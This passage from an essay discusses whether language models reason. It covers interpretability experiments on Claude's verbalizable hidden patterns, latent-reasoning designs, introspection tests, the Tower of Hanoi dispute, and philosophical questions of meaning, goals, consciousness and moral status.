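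This shows that hidden activity can carry a decision about what to do next. But a simple rule of repeating after success and switching after failure would be enough to make that decision, and neither option involved a trade-off. The driver choosing between a late train and an expensive taxi has to weigh a delay against a fare. A researcher could give a model many such choices, allow only a one-word answer, and alter the hidden activity that represents the delay or the fare. If small changes to either one shifted the choice when the options were almost equally good, that would be much better evidence of weighing.

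### What the verbalizable patterns are for

Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to a global workspace. According to the neuroscientific theory of that name, the brain does most of its work in separate specialized processes and makes only a small selection of information available to all of them. People can report this information and reason with it.

If the comparison is right, removing the patterns should harm some tasks more than others. At each token, the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns from a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero. It could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before. Its performance on school mathematics fell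 much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, apparently because the written steps replaced some of the hidden ones.

The patterns also seem to be a small part of the hidden activity, accounting for at most a tenth of its variation at any layer, but they have a disproportionate effect. The researchers constructed a pattern for each unspoken middle step without using the lens, then split it into a verbalizable part and the rest. Swapping the verbalizable part changed the answer appropriately in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped that swap from influencing the verbalizable part in later layers.

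But a model can also use information without these patterns. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Some part of the hidden activity must still have carried the information about the language, so verbalizable patterns are not the only carriers a model can use. They matter most when a task requires the model to report a content or apply it in a specified way.

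The lens can also miss a concept such as "prompt injection", or split it in two, because it assigns patterns only to concepts named by a single token. It lists words without showing how they fit together. A reader given "diver", "dolphin" and "splash" could not tell who splashed whom, just as a patient with agrammatic aphasia cannot. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the hidden activity may have further structure that the lens cannot detect. Fodor's inner code would require such structure, and so would keeping track of one of two identical bananas.

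Capacity is another limit. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, researchers using the lens could find only about six of them at any point in the list, even counting words that appeared in any relevant layer. They found one or two in a single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all the animals appeared in the lens within the first few items, including some the model had not yet read. The hidden activity probably represented the category, so this does not show that the model retained each animal separately.

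Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, though the company invited outside commentaries. One of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, is by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory. They say they exchanged several rounds of questions with the team, which revised its report partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but this falls far short of an independent test of the main results. It also says that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

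### Models that feed their states back

After its final layer, a standard transformer can continue a line of reasoning only by writing. Huang and colleagues cite two designs that loosen this restriction through latent reasoning, in which a model reasons for longer in its hidden activity.

Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed one of them in 2024, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their model feeds the hidden state it has just computed back in as the next input, where a word would normally go. A result first computed near the top layer can then reach the bottom layer without the model writing it down. Jonas Geiping and colleagues proposed the other in 2025, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model runs the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. More repetitions give it more steps without extra text.

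Either design could, in principle, help with the five cups. A model could feed back a state that represents the order CEADB, apply the next swap and feed back the result. A model with repeated layers could combine the swaps in pairs, repeating the layers more times for a longer list. This doesn't show whether training would lead a model to do either.

A hidden state can also hold much more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers. A model unsure whether the order was CEADB or BEADC could keep both possibilities in one state, with more weight on the likelier one, whereas writing an order down would commit it to one of them. But writing has the advantage that a written C is exactly a C, however uncertain the model was when it wrote it. A slightly inaccurate state carries its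 error into the next step, and the errors may grow with each step. People who calculate on paper get the same benefit from digits, and this reason to value symbols is separate from the problem of fading insights.

In 2026, much of the best evidence about large models still came from those that extend their reasoning by writing. The Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, for example, have no loop within a single pass.

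Latent reasoning would make a model's steps harder to check. Anyone can edit a step in a chain of thought, but researchers have to find out what a hidden state represents before they can do the same with it. One way would be to run the cup problem twice, copy the state for BEADC from one run into the other in place of the state for CEADB, and then swap positions 3 and 4. A model that relied on the state should finish with BEDAC.

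### Can a hidden state be a producible carrier?

Lohmar holds that a carrier must be producible and must appear in outer or inner sense. Hidden activity that merely lingers from earlier text would not meet the first condition, just as a silent trace in someone's synapses does not. The pattern for "orange" is a better candidate, because the model produced it on instruction while copying a sentence about a painting.

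Still, an instruction that names citrus fruits accounts for much of this result. In a more convincing experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed a model text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". When they asked only for the first letter of that number, numbers appeared even more often, although the model wrote just "F". When they swapped the patterns representing numbers in the forties with those representing numbers in the sixties, this answer changed to "S", but the model still broke its lines in the same places.

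The model therefore produced a carrier for the number when the task required one, and used it to reach a further result. It had not been given the number and never wrote it down. This meets the condition of producibility about as well as a person's silent counting does, at least for a single question. It is less clear whether a model can produce a carrier whenever one would be useful, as the driver can think of her brakes during a conversation about something else. In the experiments so far, the task has always come from the text the model was processing.

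Inner sense is harder to assess, but experiments on reporting provide a partial substitute. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted activity for known concepts into models and found that the models could sometimes detect and name the concepts. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with verbalizable patterns. When they inserted the pattern for "lightning" while the model processed a question about implanted thoughts, the model reported lightning, and most other concepts they tried gave similar results. These patterns can therefore produce reports of their content, unlike the brain states of people with aphantasia who try to visualize something and report no image.

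Such reports are not always reliable. When the researchers implanted no thought but began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected one, its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so the report may have had a basis in the model's hidden activity. Even an accurate report shows only that the activity was available for the answer, not that anything appeared to the model, which is what Lohmar means by inner sense.

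These carriers are more like symbols in an inner code than silent English words, because the same pattern can contribute to a word in another language. When the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big". Swapping the patterns for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The lens does identify each pattern by a word it makes the model more likely to write, but that is partly because the method can find only patterns of this kind.

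Lohmar would probably still object that nobody gave the pattern its meaning. Training shaped it, and the model never made it stand for something it had seen. The same objection would apply to many human carriers, because people do not decide what their mental images or feelings will mean either. These experiments cannot show that a meaning-giving act took place if such an act has to be an experience. But if the thinker only has to use the carrier consistently for the same thing, the spider pattern arguably qualifies, since replacing it with another animal's pattern usually produces the right answer for that animal.

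## How to tell reasoning from pattern completion by the three performances

Swapping "spider" for "ant" in a model's hidden activity changes how many legs it reports, but a critic can still say that the model has only learned which numbers go with which animals. To answer this objection, we need to know how a system that only completes patterns would behave differently from one that reasons.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the ability behind it. A model can succeed without competence if its training text contained the test questions. It can also fail despite having the ability, like a person who knows how to add but misreads a digit. A test of retaining, inferring or weighing therefore needs a control that separates the ability from other causes of success or failure.

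### Three tests and their controls

To test retaining, a researcher tells a story about a woman travelling with two identical red suitcases. Her brother, who is wearing a grey coat, carries the one containing her insulin. The researcher talks about something else for a while, then asks what the man in grey is carrying. In a control version, the brother's suitcase contains shoes and the insulin is in the other one. A system that has kept track of the right suitcase should answer differently in the two versions. A system that only completes patterns would tend to name whatever suitcases usually contain, or whatever the story mentioned last. With a language model, the researcher must also remove the story from the text before asking the question.

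To test inferring, the researcher invents an airline rule that medicine must travel in the cabin unless someone in the party is under twelve. The brother's suitcase contains medicine, so it must go in the cabin. The system should drop this conclusion if the researcher changes the intermediate step so that the suitcase contains shoes, or if a ten-year-old niece joins the trip. It should keep the conclusion if the researcher only adds that the suitcases are blue. A system that only completes patterns would probably still keep the medicine in the cabin when the niece joins, because real travel advice is to carry medicine there.

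To test weighing, the researcher offers a flight for €110 and a more comfortable train for €120, and looks for signs that the system represents both before it chooses. If it narrowly prefers the train, making the flight slightly cheaper should change its choice. But a system with a fixed rule to fly whenever the fare is below €100 could pass this test without comparing the options. As a control, the researcher can lower both prices by €20. A system that compares the options should still take the train, while one that follows the rule would fly. A system that only completes patterns would choose the option usually recommended in similar texts, and might list the advantages of the other option afterwards without having considered them.

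Similar controls work for animals, as Call's third cup did for chimpanzees. But no behavioural test can rule out every way of passing without reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass by looking up its replies in a database of all possible conversations. Millière and Buckner reply that language models differ from this machine because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount. Still, the best evidence comes from finding a state that carries the relevant information and changing it to see what effect this has.

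### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used four puzzles that could be made larger or smaller. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

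The models had to list all their moves, which a simulator then checked. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones both kinds failed almost completely. Near the puzzle size at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were mostly well below their output limit.

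Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. He credits Claude Opus with writing most of his comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. Long lists of moves also give a model many chances to make a mistake. If it gets each token right 99.99% of the time, it has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did very well, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

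In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main results still held, because the models mostly failed River Crossing even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi before nine disks, although a limit of 64,000 tokens should leave room for 12 or 13. He suggests they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write, but this does not explain wrong moves, and with eight disks the first mistake typically came around the 40th of 255 moves.

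A constant rate of mistakes does not explain the collapse either. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time makes about one mistake in 600 moves, and at that rate it should solve eight disks about 66% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks nearly every time but almost never solved eight. With ten disks it made more than 100 correct moves, yet with twelve it went wrong before the 50th. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the whole shortest solution for ten, so if the model was following that solution, it failed at moves it had made correctly with ten. This is good evidence that it was not applying one procedure consistently, although a person facing 4,095 moves might get careless too.

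The researchers also gave the models the solution procedure and were surprised that it didn't help, since following a procedure should be easier than discovering one. But the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, and a model that had already learned the procedure would gain little from being given it again. The procedure for the less familiar checkers puzzle didn't help either, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps.

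Lawsen's test has the opposite weakness. The standard program for the Tower of Hanoi probably appears many times in the training data, so a system that only completes patterns would be good at writing it. Changing a model's notes, as with the five cups, would be a better test. With three disks, the usual solution moves the smallest disk to the third peg and the middle disk to the second, then moves the smallest from the third peg to the second. Before that last move, a researcher could edit the notes to say that the smallest disk is back on the first peg. A model that uses its notes would move the disk from there, while a model that is reciting the solution would try to take it from the third peg, which is empty according to the edited notes.

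The Apple study used models from early 2025, so it doesn't show where current models would collapse. Length alone is probably not the problem, since the small transformers that He and colleagues trained could solve very long cup problems by writing out each result. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of inference than either side's Tower of Hanoi results, because nobody tells the ARC-AGI-3 player the rules.

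### Problems unlike the training data

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make only about four correct moves in River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few examples of such puzzles, because larger versions are scarce on the web. This fits critics' broader claim in 2025 that chains of thought help only with problems similar to those in the training data. If so, a model interpolates between familiar examples and will fail when it has to extrapolate beyond them.

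This is hard to test in large models, because almost anything might resemble something in their training text. Researchers therefore train small transformers on restricted data, and the results that Millière and Buckner review are mixed. Models trained only on sentences in which the verb came right next to its subject could still make the two agree when other words separated them. Other transformers were almost perfect at using known words in familiar structures, but failed almost completely when a sentence contained more nested phrases than any in training. Later work traced part of this failure to quirks in how the test represented its answers, and removing those quirks improved performance significantly.

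In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages. It could then follow instructions in a new language as accurately as people did, and it made similar mistakes. Critics replied that it failed at trivial variations, such as repeating an action more times than in training.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a network that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of each square from the network's hidden activity with an error rate of 1.7%, and when they edited that activity to change a square's state, the network changed its predicted moves. In one experiment, they left all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves out of training. The network did equally well on those games, so it cannot have memorized them. But the four openings are the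 same up to rotation or reflection, so this is weaker evidence that the network could handle something very different.

The line between what is in the training data and what is new is also not sharp. A puzzle with an invented airline rule is new as a whole, but its words and its use of "unless" are familiar. A fairer test of the critics' claim is to compare two problems with the same logical form, one about familiar things and one about invented ones. If a model does much worse on the second, it depends on familiarity more than logic requires. But people do worse on the second too, so a worse score doesn't show that a model can't reason at all.

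### Patterns and rules in the same system

People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. They are also better at checking whether a rule holds when it is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner report that language models show the same effects. Psychologists do not conclude from these effects that people cannot reason, so the effects alone cannot show that models don't reason.

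The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a more precise distinction. Some steps depend on particular contents, as when a model continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Others work the same way whatever the content, such as inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". A system can do both, and the two can interfere with each other. According to one study that Millière and Buckner cite, language models can have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world sometimes overrides it. The same model might therefore reason through a syllogism about imaginary animals but repeat what it has read when the syllogism is about whales.

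A system can switch from one method to the other during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorized the answers. After 10,000 rounds of training, it had learned a general method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them by moving around it. It then lost the parts that stored the memorized answers.

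The model's training objective was the same throughout, so the fact that training rewarded a model for predicting text doesn't show that it can only complete patterns. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the "redescription fallacy" because it confuses what shaped a system with what the system does. Pattern completion and reasoning exclude each other only as explanations of a particular answer, which came from reasoning if it depended on the content of the intermediate steps and from pattern completion if it did not.

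Even then, the line between a rule and many small patterns may be unclear. Some researchers think Othello-GPT relies on many local rules that sometimes conflict. Enough of these rules could produce the right conclusions in ordinary positions but fail in unusual ones. Some philosophers also set a higher standard for reasoning. Paul Boghossian requires the reasoner to take her premises to support her conclusion, and changing an intermediate step cannot show that a machine does this.

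### Meaning without intuition

A model that has learned only from text has never seen a banana. If carriers get their meaning only from acts that build on an intuition, as Lohmar holds, the model could pass all three tests using carriers that have no meaning. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar difficulty, the symbol grounding problem. Someone who looks up unknown words in a dictionary finds only more words, not the things they stand for.

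Lohmar allows that a person can understand a sentence about a banana he has never seen, but that person has presumably seen other bananas. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a thinker need never have sensed anything. He traces the idea to Avicenna, who in the eleventh century imagined a man created floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he exists. Chalmers's "pure thinker" has no senses or mental images, but could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes.

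Chalmers reasons that such a being is conceivable, and that what is conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be that every concept is partly sensory. He thinks the evidence supports this for "red" but not for "two". He admits that his arguments are far from conclusive, and Lohmar could reject the step from conceivability to possibility. But arithmetic is a good example to use against Lohmar, because Husserl wanted his theory of intuition to cover mathematical knowledge too. Lohmar cannot simply assume that every intuition comes from the senses.

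A pure thinker could not fully grasp concepts such as "red", "painful" or "loud". It also could not think of Barack Obama in the way we do, because nothing would connect it to him. If people told it about Obama, their use of his name could supply that connection. A text-trained model that could think would be in a similar position. It could think about bananas and know when they ripen, but it would not fully grasp what their yellow looks like. Chalmers does not claim that any language model thinks.

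Many newer models also process images, which weakens the objection that they are cut off from the world. But a model can process a picture of a banana without anything appearing to it, in which case it has no intuition in Lohmar's sense.

In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021) propose a different source of meaning. They argue that a symbol has meaning only for an interpreter and only by convention, so they judge symbol use by behaviour, such as adopting, inventing and revising conventions. In 2021 they found little evidence that language models invented symbols in pursuit of a goal, but Astra's shorthand for puzzle games now looks like an example. Convention does not fully answer Lohmar, though, because agreeing on a sign for something seems to require already being able to think of it.

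Millière and Buckner describe an account on which a hidden state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and there is a standard by which the state can be wrong. Training can provide the standard by selecting the state to track that thing. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and researchers find that its hidden state wrongly indicates a plural. If correcting the state also corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject. This account does not start from an agreement, and it distinguishes being right from seeming right, a distinction missing from Lohmar's reply to the private-language objection.

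Training a model to predict text rewards likely sentences, whether or not they are true. But later training often rewards accurate answers, and Mollo and Millière argue that this can select for states that represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident, and argue that language models meet all five conditions they take from rival theories of representation. One condition is that relations between representations should mirror relations between the things they represent. For example, GPT-3 received examples that paired words for reds with numerical colour codes, and could then predict codes for blues. It had apparently learned from text alone how colours relate to each other.

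This is good evidence that text-trained models have states with some content. It does not show that they meet Lohmar's condition if an intuition has to be an experience, but in that case his condition requires thinkers to be conscious.

### Whose goals?

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that having beliefs and desires requires stable dispositions to act as well as representations of the world. Programs that use language models to write software provide some evidence of such dispositions, since they divide a task into parts, test their code and change their plans when something fails. But users set the programs' goals, each session usually starts without memories of the last, and small changes in a prompt's wording can alter what the programs do. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, or perhaps all this varied behaviour serves one stable goal, such as pleasing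 the user. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

Passing the test of weighing doesn't show that a model has preferences of its own. If a model switches from the train to the flight when the flight gets cheaper, it has compared the options by a standard, but the standard may be entirely the traveller's. By contrast, the driver choosing between taking the train and cancelling her meeting would herself mind missing the meeting. To test for a model's own preferences, researchers could leave the goal unstated, vary the wording and see whether the model keeps making the same trade-offs.

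### Consciousness and moral status

Chalmers stipulates that his pure thinkers are conscious, but a system could pass all three tests without experiencing anything. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some think that consciousness depends on a living body. Others argue that transformers lack features that leading theories require, including a global workspace. The second reason is weaker now that Gurnee and colleagues have found workspace-like patterns in Claude models. Public opinion is no guide. In one survey, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and more frequent users tended to attribute more.

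Moral status is a separate question. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that a being can be harmed if its desires can go unsatisfied, so a machine with real desires might matter morally. They add that consciousness may be needed too. If moral status depends on pain and pleasure, thinking is not necessary for it, because a rat that failed all three tests could still be in pain. Thinking is not sufficient either. Chalmers quotes the philosopher Catherine Wilson, who says that a mind without a body would feel neither pain nor pleasure. On that view, a pure thinker could prove theorems without suffering.
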